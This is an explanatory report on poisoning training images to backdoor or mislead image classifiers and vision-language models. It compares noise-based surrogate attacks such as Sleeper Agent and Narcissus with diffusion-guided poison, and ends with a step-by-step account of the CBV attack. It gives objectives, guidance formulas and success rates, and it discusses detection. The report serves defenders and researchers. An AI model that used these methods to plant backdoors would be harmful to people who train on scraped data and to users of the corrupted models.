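# Poisoned training images made with diffusion models, compared with surrogate-model perturbation attacks

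## Poisoned training images and the ways they can be found out

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Attackers have two main ways to poison images. The older method adds faint, computed noise to real photographs. The newer one uses a diffusion model, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion, to create poisoned images or redraw existing ones. Researchers who favour the newer method argue that its images look natural, whereas added noise is visible. This claim matters to anyone who trains on images gathered from the web because it affects whether they can detect the poison by eye or with software.

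An attacker can poison a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and answers in words, using training images whose captions are accurate. For example, the attacker can start with a photograph of a dog whose caption mentions a dog, then redraw part of the picture so that, to image-recognition software, it resembles a photograph of a person with a particular faint pattern laid over it. By training on many such pairs, the model learns to connect that resemblance with the word "dog". When someone later shows it a photograph of people with the pattern on it, the model writes about dogs. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, carried out this attack with a diffusion model. One of the models they corrupted described three people at a dinner table as three dogs sharing a meal.

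The hidden behaviour in this example is called a backdoor, and the pattern that sets it off is the trigger. The dog photograph is clean-label poison because its caption still matches the picture. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also falsifies the label, for example by adding the trigger to a picture of a person and captioning it "dog". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists BadNets, from 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. It used dirty-label poisoning, with a small patch in the corner of some images and a false label on each. According to NIST, clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned samples but don't require the attacker to control the labels, which someone else may assign after the attacker submits the images.

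### Victims, surrogates and aims

Attackers seldom have access to the victim, the model that trains on the poisoned images, and often it does not yet exist when they publish the images. Instead, they compute the poison on a surrogate model of their own and hope that the effect carries over to the victim, which NIST calls transferability.

The published evidence covers three attacker aims, which call for different defences. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the victim model to misclassify only one chosen test picture, or a handful, and leaves those pictures unaltered. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* that an earlier attack needed several hundred altered images to make a model reliably misclassify a single picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

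A backdoor can affect more pictures, since the trigger works on any suitable picture the attacker later adds it to. Researchers measure its strength by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the victim model gives the attacker's chosen output. In some recent attacks, the training images contain only features associated with the trigger and not the trigger itself, so a defender who searches them for a repeated patch will find nothing.

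The remaining aim is to degrade the model's performance indiscriminately, which NIST calls availability poisoning. Image owners can use the same idea defensively, altering their pictures before posting them so that a model trained on them without permission learns nothing useful. These altered pictures are called unlearnable examples. Souri and colleagues explain that availability attacks on modern networks often plant "shortcuts", easy regularities that let the victim model reduce its training error without learning what the classes look like. These attacks often require altering a large proportion of the training set.

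Targeted and backdoor attacks can work with far less poisoned data. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, was 5% in the dog example, but *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) cites a clean-label backdoor that worked at 0.05%. An outsider could poison a share that small. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale set of 400 million captioned images, by buying expired domains that the set still linked to. That share is about 40,000 images.

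### Two kinds of limit on the change

An attacker who adds noise to a photograph usually accepts a cap on how far any pixel may move. If $x_b$ is the original and $\delta$ the added noise, the poisoned image is

$$x_p = x_b + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Image files commonly store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight steps. A change within this budget is called pixel-bounded. The bound is easy to state and check, but it limits visibility only indirectly, since speckle of the same size is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

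Unrestricted poison can change a pixel by any amount, provided the whole picture still looks natural. Guo and colleagues describe their aim in these terms, and they report similarity to the original only for reference. A redrawn dog might have slightly different fur or a differently shaped ear, with large changes to thousands of pixels but nothing that looks wrong to a viewer. No formula defines "looks natural", so people have to look at the images to check that claim, whereas a simple subtraction can show that no pixel changed by more than 8/255.

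### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training begins with a clean image $x_0$, which the training program mixes with random Gaussian noise $n$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n .$$

Most papers write the noise as $\varepsilon$, but this report uses $n$ because $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The step number $t$ runs from 0 to a final step $T$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0, so almost only noise is left by the last step. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the picture has a weight of 0.5 and the noise has a weight of about 0.87.

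A neural network $n_\theta(x_t, t)$ then receives the noisy image and the step number and has to predict the noise. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, give the training objective as the plain squared error between the predicted and the true noise. Once the network can do this, anyone can rearrange the mixing formula to estimate the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

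*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the same estimate from Tweedie's formula, a result in statistics, and identifies it as the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. Early on, when many different pictures are still possible, that average is a blur. So the generator does not jump to it. In one common procedure it mixes the estimate with the predicted noise again at a slightly lower noise level,

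$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;n_\theta(x_t,t),$$

and repeats this until no noise remains. Starting from pure noise gives a new picture. Starting from a partly noised photograph gives a redrawn one, which keeps more of the original the less noise went in. Stable Diffusion runs the whole process on a latent code, a compressed representation of the image, and decodes the result at the end.

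The predicted noise has a second reading, and steering depends on it. Write $p(x_t)$ for how probable a given noisy image is. The gradient of its logarithm, called the score, is the direction in which a small change to the pixels makes the image more probable fastest. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, compares following such a gradient to moving downhill in a landscape. Dhariwal and Nichol give the link to the network:

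$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;n_\theta(x_t,t).$$

Noise makes a picture less like real pictures, and the score points the other way.

Guidance adds a second gradient. Suppose a classifier gives the probability $p(y \mid x_t)$ that a noisy image shows class $y$, say a corgi. The generator can then follow

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t),$$

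where the first term pulls towards pictures in general and the second towards corgis, with a strength $s$ that the user sets. In terms of the network, this amounts to replacing the predicted noise with

$$\hat{n} = n_\theta(x_t,t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

Dhariwal and Nichol were not writing about poisoning, but one of their observations matters for it. At a guidance strength of 1, their classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% chance of belonging to the requested class, but the pictures did not look like members of that class. Only stronger guidance, up to 10 in their corgi example, produced recognisable members. Weak guidance therefore shifted the classifier's output without making the class visible to a person, which is roughly what a poisoner wants. Stronger guidance also reduced variety. With an unconditional model, recall, a measure of how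 much of the real range of images the generator covers, fell from 0.63 without guidance to 0.44 at a strength of 10.

The goal need not be a class. Souri and colleagues use universal guidance, in which an ordinary model $f$ looks at the clean-image estimate and a loss $\ell$ measures how far that estimate is from some goal $c$:

$$\hat{n} = n_\theta(x_t,t) + s(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(c, f(\hat{x}_0)\big).$$

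The sign flips because the guidance now lowers a loss instead of raising a probability. The attacker does not need to train a special classifier on noisy images, since $f$ is applied only to the estimate, and can choose a loss that falls as the image becomes more effective poison. When the attacker does not know the victim model, $f$ is a surrogate. Diffusion attacks of this kind therefore use surrogate models, as noise attacks do, but they use the gradient differently.

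### Measuring how far an image has moved

Papers on both methods support their claims of stealth with the same few numbers. The simplest is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MAX is the highest possible pixel value and MSE the average squared difference between the two images. The unit is the decibel, and higher means closer. A perturbation budget puts a floor under PSNR, because the average squared difference cannot exceed $\varepsilon^2$. For 8/255 the floor is about 30.1 decibels and for 16/255 about 24.0. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured 24.2 for the training images of Narcissus, a clean-label noise attack with a budget of 16/255, on CIFAR-10. Narcissus evidently spends nearly its whole allowance on nearly every pixel.

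SSIM (structural similarity index) compares small patches of the two images for brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between the network's internal activations. Lower LPIPS scores are better, and 0 means no difference. *Structured Diffusion Bridges* (2026) describes PSNR as a measure of pixel error, SSIM of local structure and LPIPS of perceptual quality.

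PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS each have a weakness. PSNR compares pixels independently, so the same amount of error counts equally whether it forms a visible smudge or disappears into texture. SSIM responds to structure, but *ChatVis* (2025) points out that even its multi-scale version does not account for one image being shifted relative to the other, a change few viewers would mind. LPIPS is closer to human judgement, but its value depends on which network computes it. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) warns that neither a high SSIM nor a low LPIPS guarantees that the objects in the picture, or their attributes and positions, have stayed the same.

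Two attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 show how badly the numbers can mislead. BadNets adds a patch that people spot easily, while Narcissus spreads noise over the whole image.

| CIFAR-10 | Largest pixel change (full range = 1) | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.811 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 |
| Narcissus, training images | 0.063 | 24.2 | 0.818 | 0.0545 |

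PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all rate the obvious patch as closer to the original, because they average over the image and the patch covers few pixels. Only the largest pixel change ranks the two in the opposite order. Scores also depend on which images were measured. Narcissus strengthens its trigger at test time, which lowers its PSNR to 14.9. Scores for triggered test images are therefore a poor guide to the training set, and vice versa.

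A more basic limit is that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all need the original image, which the attacker has but someone inspecting scraped data does not. An image generated from scratch has no original at all. A good score is evidence that an image stayed close to its source, but it doesn't show whether the image would look suspicious to someone who hasn't seen that source.

### Four meanings of "detectable"

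Claims that poison is "stealthy" or "undetectable" tend to run together four questions, and the evidence on them comes from different experiments.

A person who can recognize the subject of an image can check whether it matches its label or caption. This check usually catches dirty-label poison, but it misses clean-label poison, which is designed to match its label, even when the image has been clumsily altered.

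One way to find a poisoned image is to check whether it looks altered, regardless of its label. Signs include specks in a plain background, a patch, a seam or an oddly drawn paw. When advocates of diffusion poison call it natural, they mean that it doesn't look altered.

Zeng and colleagues asked 48 professional inspectors to judge whether CIFAR-10 images were clean and matched their labels, with a single answer covering both questions. The inspectors caught 91.67% of the poisoned samples when the attacker had changed only labels. When the attacker had changed only images, they missed more than 86%, which was little better than guessing. A single detection rate for human inspection would have hidden the fact that people were mostly catching wrong labels.

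Software can look for patterns that people can't see, either in an image's pixels or in its features, which are the numbers a network computes from the image on the way to its answer. NIST gives the example of activation clustering, which groups the images of a class by their features and looks for a cluster separate from the rest. Software can also look for traces that an image generator leaves in its pictures. Being invisible to people doesn't protect an attack from these checks. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that attacks with invisible triggers can even be more noticeable in the features than attacks with visible ones.

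An inspector can look for signs of poison once the model has been trained. The inspector may try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably makes the model assign inputs to one class, or may look inside the model for components that respond unusually strongly to a trigger. Availability poisoning is comparatively easy to notice because accuracy collapses, whereas a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged. In tests by Tajalli and colleagues, a clean CIFAR-10 classifier scored 94.7% on ordinary images, and one with a Narcissus backdoor that worked on every triggered input scored 94.4%. Even when an inspector finds signs of poison in the model, they do not by themselves identify the images responsible.

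Poison that leaves a small trace in one place may leave a large one in another. Tajalli and colleagues ran ten backdoor attacks and measured the traces each left in the image, in the features and in the model's parameters. They then compared how the three measurements ranked the attacks, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was −0.09 between image and features, −0.28 between image and parameters, and 0.42 between features and parameters, the only pair that agreed to any extent. Clean-label attacks tended to leave large traces in the image and small ones in the parameters. None of the ten attacks makes its poison with a diffusion model, so the study doesn't show where diffusion poison would rank.

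Traces can also be small because the model hardly learned the backdoor, rather than because the attack is well concealed. On Tiny-ImageNet, another standard image collection, an attack called BppAttack succeeded on 98% of triggered inputs at a poisoning rate of 5%, and one measure of how far triggered images stood apart in the features was 1.36. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the measure dropped to 0.049, but the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time.

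## How surrogate-model attacks add noise, and why the noise shows

The best-known attacks that use a surrogate model to compute noise and add it to photographs date from 2019 to 2024. Papers on poisoned images made with diffusion models use these attacks as standard baselines.

### The loop that makes the noise

The attacker first chooses a base image $x_b$, usually from the class that they want the victim model to predict by mistake. For example, to make a classifier mistake warplanes for French bulldogs, the attacker uses correctly labelled photographs of French bulldogs. The attacker also chooses an objective $J$, a number that falls as the altered image becomes better poison.

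Running the image through the surrogate gives the gradient of $J$. For every colour value in the picture, the gradient tells the attacker whether raising that value would raise or lower $J$, and how steeply. The attacker then moves each value one small step in the direction that lowers $J$ and pulls back any value that has gone past the perturbation budget:

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta J(x_b+\delta)),\;-\varepsilon,\;\varepsilon\big).$$

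Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the sign function turns each gradient value into +1, −1 or 0. The attacker repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Researchers call the loop projected gradient descent. They also use it to fool models that are already trained, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it in that setting. The projection, or pulling back, is simple for a pixel limit, and *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the exact solution, which clips each value separately to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.

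Choosing $J$ is hard. Ideally it would measure how the victim model behaves after training, but every change to the poison alters the whole course of training. Computing an exact gradient would require working backwards through the full training run, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, describe as intractable for deep networks. By their count, even MetaPoison, an earlier attack that followed only a couple of training steps, took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data. Most attackers therefore use an objective that takes less computation and needs no simulated training.

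### Matching features

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, made the features of each poisoned image match those of a triggered picture. They solved

$$\min_{x_p}\;\|f(x_p)-f(\tilde{x}_s)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_p-x_b\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where $x_p$ is the poisoned image, $f$ gives the features from a late layer of the surrogate, and $\tilde{x}_s$ is a picture from the class under attack with the trigger, a small coloured patch, pasted on. In the bulldog example, $x_p$ still looks like a bulldog and carries the label "French bulldog", but its features resemble those of a warplane with the patch. A victim model that learns to call such features "French bulldog" will then do the same for real warplanes with the patch. The patch itself never appears in the training data.

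A poison matched to one patched warplane might work only for that photograph. To avoid this, Saha and colleagues drew new source pictures at every step, pasted the patch at random positions, and paired each poison with a nearby patched picture in feature space. They tested ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, with a budget of 16/255. For each pair, they added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones from the same class and trained a classifier to tell the two classes apart. The classifier was 43.7% accurate on patched source pictures, compared with 98.7% for a clean model, but still 98.2% accurate on unpatched pictures.

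The test conditions favoured the attacker. The victim was a pretrained AlexNet in which only the last layer was trained, and the surrogate was the same network, so the features that the attacker had matched did not change during training. In a further experiment with features from an earlier layer, Saha and colleagues retrained three of the victim's layers instead of one, and accuracy on patched pictures recovered from 50.4% to 64.6%.

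A network trained from scratch has no fixed features to match. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested the hidden-trigger attack on three such networks, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 16/255. The attack succeeded on an average of 4.09% of triggered images.

### Matching gradients

Geiping and colleagues used the way networks learn instead. At each training step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ and moves the parameters against it. Suppose the attacker wants one particular photograph of an otter, $x^t$, to come out as a Labrador retriever, $y^{\text{adv}}$. Training on the otter with that false label would produce the gradient

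$$g_{\text{adv}}=\nabla_\theta\,L\big(F(x^t;\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big),$$

where $F$ is the surrogate and $L$ the ordinary training loss. The attacker can't insert a mislabelled otter without risking discovery, but can alter correctly labelled Labradors until they produce a similar gradient:

$$g_{\text{poison}}=\sum_i\nabla_\theta\,L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big),\qquad J=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\,g_{\text{poison}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|}.$$

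The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $J$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. When $J$ is small, a training step that improves the model's performance on Labradors also moves it towards the mistake about the otter.

Geiping and colleagues proved that if the victim's training gradient stays within 90 degrees of $g_{\text{adv}}$ and the training steps are small enough, every step lowers the loss on the attacker's false label. The proof doesn't guarantee the first condition, because the attacker aligns the gradients for one fixed set of parameters, whereas the victim's parameters start at random values and change during training. But in a poisoned training run that they measured, the alignment stayed positive throughout.

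Ordinary training can also weaken the attack, because training programs usually shift, crop and flip pictures at random. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Witches' Brew, these changes cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied similar random changes while computing the noise, the rate rose to 91.25%.

Sleeper Agent uses gradient matching to plant a backdoor. It replaces the single otter picture with an average over many pictures from the source class, each with the trigger patch added, so the victim learns to respond to the patch on pictures it has never seen. It also starts from base images that produce large training gradients, and it retrains the surrogate on the unfinished poison several times so that the surrogate comes to resemble a poisoned victim. Together, these additions raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.95% to 85.27%.

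### Narcissus and Shadowcast

Most of these attacks compute different noise for every image. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) computes one pattern, adds it to many images of the target class, and reuses it as the trigger. Earlier attackers chose an arbitrary trigger and had to force the victim model to learn the link between it and the target class. The Narcissus pattern points "towards the inside" of the class, so it already contains features that a surrogate model associates with that class. Computing it takes only examples of the target class and some related public pictures, whereas feature and gradient matching also need pictures of the class to be misclassified. On Tiny-ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the data caused the victim model to classify 85.81% of triggered images as the target class.

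*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied feature matching to vision-language models. In one task, the attacker alters photographs of healthy meals within 8/255 until the model's image encoder gives them the features of junk food. The captions describe the healthy food shown. After training on these pairs, the model describes junk food as nutritious. The attack needs no trigger, because any ordinary picture of junk food has those features. As in the AlexNet tests, the victim's image encoder stays frozen during this kind of training, which suits feature matching. Guo and colleagues class *Shadowcast* as a dirty-label attack because the attacker writes new captions, but those captions match the pictures, so its poison is clean-label by the definition used here.

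### Why so many pixels reach the limit

Taking the sign of the gradient discards its size, so a pixel that hardly affects $J$ moves as far as one that affects it strongly. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) writes the one-step attack as $\delta=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, where $g$ is the gradient. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore changes by the full limit, $\varepsilon$.

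Smaller steps usually give much the same result. Xu and colleagues ran 2,000 steps, first of 0.2/255 and later of 0.1/255. At 0.2/255, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches a limit of 8/255 after 40 steps and stays there. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that attacks of this type often get stuck alternating between points on the boundary of the allowed region, and never found them stuck in its interior. It suggests this happens because nearly all of the allowed region lies close to the boundary when an image has thousands of values.

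That explains only part of the effect, because an image is on the boundary if even one of its pixel values has changed by the maximum allowed amount. If an attacker drew every change at random from the allowed range, the image would almost certainly be near the boundary, but the average squared change would be only a third of the maximum. Most pixels reach the limit because the attack repeatedly changes each one in the same direction.

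The amount of noise also depends on the attacker's settings. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that with some standard step sizes, the noise stayed well below the attack's budget. Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent both take the sign of an averaged gradient, but Saha and colleagues describe ordinary gradient descent followed by projection, without mentioning a sign step. An inspector therefore can't assume that every attack with a budget of 16/255 uses all of it.

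### Why viewers notice it in the sky before the grass

Speckle shows less in grass than in a clear sky because neighbouring pixels in grass already differ, which makes the added differences harder to see. Vision scientists call this masking. Guo and colleagues observed the consequence in images from earlier clean-label attacks, where noisy spots remained visible in the background even though the attacks kept strictly to their limits. Their evidence is a set of example images, which show where the noise is visible but not how often people notice it.

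The arrangement of the noise matters as much as its size. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, used the smoothness of natural images to work out which pattern would stand out most from them statistically. With $g_i$ as the change to pixel $i$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, their measure is

$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,$$

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Brightening the whole picture evenly makes the first sum zero. A checkerboard, in which every pixel moves the opposite way from its neighbours, makes it as large as possible. At the same budget, both changes give the same PSNR, but one produces a slightly lighter photograph and the other a fine grid.

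Noise from sign steps falls between these extremes. Nothing in the loop makes neighbouring pixels move together. If their signs were independent, half of all neighbouring pairs would move in opposite directions, and with each pixel moving by 16/255, the difference between them would change by 32/255. The Narcissus paper says its basic triggers contain "a lot of high-frequency artifacts", meaning abrupt changes from one pixel to the next. Zeng and colleagues could also make a smoother version by constraining the pattern, so the attack can work without this roughness.

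The objectives do not reward images for looking natural. Feature matching measures distance in a network's features and gradient matching measures an angle between gradients, and neither measure gets worse when speckle appears in a sky. Geiping and colleagues point out that without the pixel limit, the best poison for their objective would be the target picture itself, an otter labelled "Labrador". The poisoned dog photo still looks like a dog only because of that limit. They also say they did not try to hide the poison further by minimising perceptual scores, although an attacker could add a term for this to $J$.

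### What a larger budget buys

For a budget of $\varepsilon$, PSNR is lowest when every pixel value changes by exactly $\varepsilon$. This floor is $-20\log_{10}\varepsilon$ decibels when the full range of pixel values is 1. The table lists these floors with Sleeper Agent's success rates on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, a common image classifier, as both surrogate and victim. The results for 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set, come from the original paper. The results for 50 images come from Souri and colleagues' tests for their 2024 paper on guided diffusion.

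| Budget ε | Lowest possible PSNR (decibels) | Success with 50 poisoned images | Success with 500 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.1 | not tested | not tested |
| 8/255 | 30.1 | 6.91% | 37.32% |
| 12/255 | 26.5 | 13.58% | 63.31% |
| 16/255 | 24.0 | 29.11% | 85.27% |
| 0.1 (25.5/255) | 20.0 | not tested | not tested |

Each doubling of the budget lowers the floor by about 6 decibels. The table includes a row for 0.1 because Guo and colleagues list a "perturbation rate" of 0.1 for the older attacks in their comparison. If that figure is the pixel budget, it allows considerably more noise than the usual 8/255 or 16/255.

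A measured PSNR also shows how much of its budget an attack has used. If half the values change by the maximum and the rest don't change, the PSNR is 3 decibels above the floor. In the Narcissus images that Tajalli and colleagues measured, the average squared change was about 97% of the maximum. A PSNR well below the floor for the stated budget means the attacker exceeded the budget, someone measured the wrong images, or the images changed in some other way, such as by resizing.

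Attackers accept visible noise because it makes their attacks succeed more often. With 50 images, raising the noise limit from 8/255 to 16/255 made Sleeper Agent about four times as successful. In the same 2024 tests, Witches' Brew with 50 images never succeeded at 8/255 or 12/255, but succeeded 20% of the time at 16/255. An attacker can also compensate for a lower noise limit by using more images. Sleeper Agent did better with 500 images at 8/255 than with 50 at 16/255, so a low noise limit doesn't by itself make an attack harmless. These rates are averages, and success varies widely between pairs of classes. The original Sleeper Agent paper reports a 24.71% success rate for 50 images at 16/255, compared with 29.11% in the 2024 tests.

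Researchers have also changed how they describe the same budget. The Sleeper Agent paper captions its ImageNet examples at 16/255 as barely distinguishable from the originals by eye, though it also cites work in which people detected poisoned samples effectively. In 2024, several of the same researchers wrote that budgets such as 16/255 "are more easily detectable during data inspection". Claims that noise at 16/255 is imperceptible therefore need evidence from viewers.

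### How much of the noise comes from the surrogate

A surrogate that differs from the victim can lead to more noise because the poison works less well, and the attacker may allow larger changes to compensate. Sleeper Agent poison computed on one ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time against two other network designs, compared with 85.27% against another ResNet-18. When Geiping and colleagues attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model they couldn't inspect, they raised the perturbation budget to 32/255, which puts the PSNR floor at 18.0. The false label was the top answer in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them.

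Attackers can also improve transfer without adding noise, by using more than one surrogate. Souri and colleagues computed poison on a mixture of two other network designs, and it succeeded against ResNet-18 70.30% of the time with the budget still at 16/255. When the surrogate closely matches the victim, a larger budget may achieve little. With AlexNet's features frozen, raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 lowered accuracy on patched pictures only from 46.0% to 42.2%.

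An attack can also produce noise without a surrogate. Yang and colleagues add a checkerboard directly to photographs, with no model, gradient or optimiser. Every pixel changes by the maximum allowed amount unless that would take it beyond black or white, so the PSNR is at or very near the lowest value the limit permits. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images at 10/255, the checkerboard backdoor worked on 95.72% of triggered images. In the same comparison, Narcissus and Sleeper Agent both stayed below 1%, even with a surrogate of the same design as the victim, though Sleeper Agent was designed for far more poisoned images. The checkerboard was most effective on portraits of faces, where it reached 100%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the portraits' smooth backgrounds make the pattern easier for a model to learn, and smooth backgrounds are also where a person would most easily see it.

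Guo and colleagues attribute the visible noise in earlier poison to surrogate models, but their own diffusion attack also uses one. It is CLIP, which maps pictures and captions to features that can be compared. They make the trigger by following the sign of CLIP's gradient under a limit on pixel changes, which produces a noise pattern that they add to pictures at test time. To make the training images, they use CLIP's gradient to guide the diffusion model, with no limit on pixel changes.

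## How a diffusion model can be steered to produce a poisoned image

### Fooling finished models without a pixel limit

Researchers first dropped the pixel limit in work on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so that an already trained model gives wrong outputs for them. They objected that a change can stay within the limit and still be visible. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, look for the picture that makes the model's loss as large as possible while still looking natural. The earlier attacks they list bent shapes slightly, changed textures or shifted colours. Other researchers altered latent codes in generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, but Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, judge the quality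 of the resulting pictures to be poor. Chen and colleagues instead altered the latent codes of Stable Diffusion, reasoning that a generator trained on millions of natural images would keep the results realistic. Guo, Pang and colleagues' method, AdvDiffVLM, changes the denoising steps themselves, using CLIP to steer the generator. In one of their examples, it made a vision-language model describe a photograph of an antique car as a woman on a bench.

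An adversarial example only has to fool a trained model on that one image, whereas poison has to change what a model learns in a way that carries over to photographs the attacker never altered. CBV, whose lead author is a different Guo, borrows its steering method from AdvDiffVLM but uses it for poisoning. AdvDiffVLM gives the victim model redrawn images at test time, while CBV uses them only in training, so CBV's evidence that they look natural applies to the training images and not to the triggered ones.

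### One dog photograph, step by step

In the person-to-dog attack, Guo and colleagues begin with the trigger. They compute a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that has a similar effect on almost any picture. Write $\phi$ for CLIP's image features and $\psi$ for its text features. For many ordinary pictures $x$ with captions $y$, they look for the pattern $\delta$ that makes

$$\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(y)\big)$$

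as small as possible, within a limit on the size of $\delta$. The cosine measures how well a picture matches its caption, so the pattern drives pictures away from their own captions. It has no particular connection with dogs. Adding it to a photograph of a person gives the triggered picture, $x_{\text{trig}}$, which comes with a text $y_{\text{trig}}$ describing it.

The attacker also needs a photograph of a dog, $x_0$, with an accurate caption, and has to decide which part of it to redraw. Grad-CAM, a method for showing which regions of a picture count most towards a classifier's answer, supplies a heatmap. A classifier's late layers hold many coarse grids, $A^k$, each recording where the network responded to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the class score $s^c$ would rise, on average, if the responses in that grid grew stronger:

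$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{H'W'}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{heatmap}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big),$$

where $H'$ and $W'$ are the height and width of the grid. The attacker enlarges the heatmap to the size of the photograph and keeps the places above a threshold. These form the mask $M$, which is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. In a picture of a dog on a lawn, the mask would probably cover much of the dog and little of the grass.

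Next, the attacker mixes random noise into the dog photograph, stopping while the dog's outline is still visible. More noise gives a more realistic result but a weaker likeness, according to *SDEdit* (2021), a paper on this way of editing pictures. CBV's text describes this partly noised start, which fits the rest of the method, but its printed algorithm starts from pure noise. Nothing of the original dog would then remain inside the mask, and the generator would need some other instruction, such as a text prompt, to draw a dog there.

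While the generator removes the noise, CLIP guides it through the clean-image estimate, $\hat{x}_0$. One gradient brings the estimate's features closer to those of the triggered picture, and another brings them closer to those of its text. Both count only inside the mask, so the score becomes

$$s'(x_t)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+M\odot\Big[\lambda_I\nabla_{x_t}\cos\big(\phi(\hat{x}_0),\phi(x_{\text{trig}})\big)+\lambda_T\nabla_{x_t}\cos\big(\phi(\hat{x}_0),\psi(y_{\text{trig}})\big)\Big].$$

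Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the weights $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_T$ set the strength of the image and text guidance. A small step along $s'$, plus a little fresh random noise, gives the next image in the sequence.

When the denoising ends, the attacker pastes the redrawn region back into the original photograph:

$$x_p=(1-M)\odot x_0+M\odot\hat{x}_0.$$

Every pixel outside the mask is then exactly as the camera recorded it, and the caption stays as it was.

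The pasting leaves a possible weakness at the edge of the mask. *Blended Diffusion for Text-driven Editing of Natural Images* (Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried, 2022) had already used CLIP to steer a diffusion model inside a chosen region, for ordinary photo editing. That method blends noised versions of the original photograph into the picture during denoising, so that the new region will join the old one without a seam. It also penalises changes outside the region, according to the survey *Conditional Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024). CBV does neither, and pastes only once, at the end, along a hard-edged mask. Starting from a partly noised photograph should keep the two sides roughly aligned, but an inspector who suspects this kind of poison has reason to look closely at the outlines of the main subject.

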